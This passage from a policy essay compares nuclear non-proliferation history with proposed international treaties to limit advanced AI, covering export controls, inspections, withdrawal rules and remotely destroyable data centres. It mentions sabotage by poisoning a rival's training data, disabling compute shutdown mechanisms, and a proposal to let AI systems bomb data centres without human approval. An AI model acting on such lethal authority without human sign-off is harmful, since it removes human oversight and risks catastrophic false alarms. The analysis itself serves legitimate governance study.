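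Each could also resort to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) think either country could slow the other down, even if the other refused inspections, by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips with malicious software. But delaying a rival's project is easier than making the rival sign a treaty.

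An agreement between the two would therefore look more like Soviet-American arms control than coerced adherence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One compares the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb.

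China may not feel that vulnerable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of China's. It argues that a confident, rising power is unlikely to accept such an intrusive agreement to avoid a danger it may not see. A Plan A co-author replied that the trailing country will usually have more reason to want a deal. If so, the leading country will have less reason to offer one.

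### Whether dependent states would still want the technology

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other state to follow if the United States and China lead. Some of those states have leverage. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but it relies on American arms and would be the first to suffer if it stopped selling chips. The draft suggests that Taiwan adhere informally, as it does to the NPT.

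Unlike a nuclear weapon, which can protect its owner, a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten its owner too. A government that believed this would have little reason to build one, and would hedge only in case others cheated. Governments that signed only under threat would mostly be those that did not believe it, so coercion would bring in the members most likely to hedge.

The NPT allowed five states to keep their weapons, which left other states with one motive to hedge. An AI limit that applied to everyone would remove that motive. MIRI's draft would ban the largest training runs everywhere, but it would not treat all states equally. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve medium-sized runs in writing. Brazil has objected to unequal nuclear rules for decades and would probably object to these.

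The civil case for data centres is far stronger than it was for the enrichment plants in Japan and Brazil. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. Worldwide spending on data centres will be almost $1 trillion. A Carnegie Endowment study of data-centre siting estimates that opening a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million. Owning a data centre would therefore reveal almost nothing about a government's intentions. Unregistered chips or research hidden from inspectors would be much better evidence of hedging.

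### Export controls and China's chip industry

American controls on AI chips are the nearest current equivalent to denying Brazil nuclear technology. The United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20 too, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It agreed to allow H20 sales that summer, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200.

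China's reluctance to buy the H20 suggests that it wanted more than a cheap supply of chips. It may have feared depending on a supplier that had just cut it off. Industrial policy explains the decision about as well, since keeping Nvidia out also helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

China created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so the controls did not start the effort. It added a third fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, and the controls probably made that spending more urgent. Brazil's armed forces likewise wanted their own centrifuges, and foreign refusals were another reason to build them.

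China's chip programme is therefore both industrial policy and insurance against an embargo. If China signed an AI treaty, the programme's factories would become latent capability, although China is not building them as a hedge against one. They also weaken any future threat to cut off China's chips. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, contrasts "compute containment" with a strategy of AI diplomacy. A supplier keeps some leverage over foreign customers by selling them chips, and refusing to sell encourages them to make their own.

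### National computing programmes elsewhere

Dependent states are also building AI capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for large AI data centres. That October, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies.

These programmes look mostly like industrial policy. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top Carnegie's ranking of places to build data centres, largely because major projects move fastest there, and Germany comes last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind India among others, so governments have a good commercial reason to hurry. South Korea's programme would also be a poor hedge against the United States. It adds to the country's latent capability, but the chips come from an American company, so South Korea remains just as dependent on its supplier.

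The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes something closer to a hedge against relying on American or Chinese AI. It urges "bridge powers", countries outside the two leading ones, to act "before dependencies deepen" by sharing data centres and the expensive first stage of training, so that they can reach the frontier and keep up with it. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. If a treaty came later, the members would be reluctant to give up a shared capability that they had built partly for security.

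### States that refuse to join, or leave

MIRI's draft is much stricter with outsiders than the NPT:

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to non-members | Members may sell nuclear material and equipment under safeguards | Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them |
| Notice of withdrawal | Three months | 12 months |
| Equipment after withdrawal | No duty to give it up | The state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
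| Force | Not mentioned | A last resort against any state, member or not, that is trying to build superintelligence |

Members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. They could then turn to cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the coalition could stop this too.

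Plan A's rules are less formal. It would ban training methods everywhere once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered them unsafe, so a state could not escape the ban by staying out. In return, other countries would hold 45 per cent of the world's compute by 2040, according to Forethought, up from 12 per cent before the agreement.

Nuclear history suggests that dependent states would sign an AI treaty if pressed, just as South Korea and Taiwan gave in to pressure from Canada and the United States. But they might still hedge afterwards, because they would keep their monitored chips, as Taiwan kept its reactor after 1977.

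The withdrawal rule is meant to stop a state from leaving with those chips, but a government that had decided to leave would be the least willing to hand them over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. Military strikes might work once, but after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to secret enrichment. A government bombed for keeping its chips might similarly spread the remaining ones among small hidden sites. Enforcing the rule against the United States or China could mean war.

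### Data centres that a rival can destroy

Plan A would keep adding chips, so it needs a way to remove them quickly if the agreement fails. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, next to China, and nearly all of China's would be in Canada, next to the United States. Each country's chips would stop working unless the other kept sending an encrypted message. A government that caught the other cheating could stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

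Plan A chooses these sites because the owner could not defend them. It expects a retreating owner to destroy its own equipment to keep it from the rival, so neither side would have to bomb anything. If the sites were further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, or the owner might keep them. Each side would then rely on its stored chips after the equipment was destroyed.

Forethought doubts this would work fast enough. A cheater might finish its intelligence explosion, or copy its best models elsewhere, in the few days its rival took to notice. It could also disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand and fly in troops to defend the sites. A third power could also make enforcement harder. If Europe, for example, had some data centres near China and others near the United States, neither country could destroy them all alone.

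Forethought's greatest worry is that a government would not carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would, under Plan A, discourage a government from punishing a cheater, because it would lose its own data centres in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia has lobbied successfully against export controls, which threatened far less.

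An example with invented numbers shows how these doubts combine. Suppose a government values its data centres and factories at 30 and avoiding catastrophe at 100. If it thinks a rival's breakout has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, stopping the breakout is worth 50, and it should accept the loss of 30. If it also thinks there is a 50% chance that destruction would come too late, the expected benefit falls to 25, which is less than the loss, and it should do nothing.

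Destruction would also weaken China relative to the United States. Under Plan A's projections for 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States. If both countries had only their stored chips, it would have a tenth as much. China would therefore be reluctant to start the destruction even in response to a real violation, while the United States might be tempted to start it without one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite concern, that China might start the destruction because its economy relied less on AI chips. It adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI breakout had begun.

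Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. The scheme would also leave hidden chips and researchers' knowledge intact.

### Inspectors who stay

MIRI's draft would put monitored data centres under continuous inspection and switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The US has a domestic precedent in nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial plant. Choussat and Khoja would also put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, where they would work beside employees and could read their messages, code and computing records, but not alter them. Choussat and Khoja think the system needs no new technology because most AI companies already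 keep such records.

Inspectors with this access could enforce detailed rules, such as how long AI systems may work unsupervised or which skills a company may train. They would also learn how the rival builds its models. Brazil put screens around its centrifuges to prevent this. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most AI secrets, so inspections would reveal little more. That may be true, but inspections would still make it easier for the weaker side to catch up.

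Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks China is poorly suited to independent auditing and to truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. Even if companies cooperated, a state could still have secret sites, as Taiwan did despite promising unlimited access. Under MIRI's draft, states would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each visit unanimously. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own spies.

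### Limits on building, and shared services

The draft would also let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand a little. Even members would need the Council's consent to buy chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Like a promise not to enrich, a cap would be easiest to impose on states that had built nothing yet, so governments that expected one would have a reason to build early. A cap would also preserve existing inequalities, since the largest American companies account for about two-thirds of this year's spending. Other states might see it as a way to protect an American advantage, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

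Access to AI services could make a cap more acceptable. MIRI suggests offering members AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Hatz describes a similar proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which countries that regulate frontier AI share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to those that do not take part.

Like a fuel bank, this would help most with the fear of being cut off, but a service is easier to withdraw than fuel. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, whereas a cloud provider can disconnect a customer at once. A state would be safer with monitored chips and approved models on its own territory, but they would also give it more latent capability. Shared services might satisfy most businesses, but they would not satisfy governments that want to build frontier models themselves, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends.

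### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

According to Hatz, critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect, develops quickly and unpredictably, and belongs largely to private companies. People also disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that comparing the two technologies can be useful even where they differ, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the nuclear cases, but it does not make predictions from them reliable.

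The most serious difference is that AI is in constant civil use. Unlike Iraq's nuclear scientists under sanctions, AI engineers under a limit would still have ordinary products to work on, so a state could stay ready to resume the restricted work without anyone deciding that it should. Japan's nuclear fuel cycle is a closer comparison, and it suggests that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a state was hedging or just running a civil industry.

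A centrifuge plant can produce weapons material decades after it opens, but an AI chip is usually replaced by a better one within a few years. A hedging state would therefore have to keep buying new chips, and its suppliers could refuse to sell them. An agreement that stopped the development of better chips would weaken this limit, because the state's old chips would stay competitive for longer.

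A state that could steal a rival's AI model would have less need to hedge by preserving its own. According to one study in Hatz's review, even security as tight as the Manhattan Project's would not stop key AI ideas from leaking. But a state that stole a model would still need chips to run it, and chips are hard to copy.

Private ownership makes it harder to tell whether a state is hedging on AI than it was in the nuclear cases. State bodies ran most of the weapons programmes, although South Korean scientists apparently enriched uranium in 2000 without their government's knowledge. Companies own most AI chips and employ most AI researchers. A company might keep a forbidden model for commercial reasons after its government had sincerely agreed to delete it. Foreign inspectors who found the copy would have to work out whether the state was hedging or had failed to control the company.
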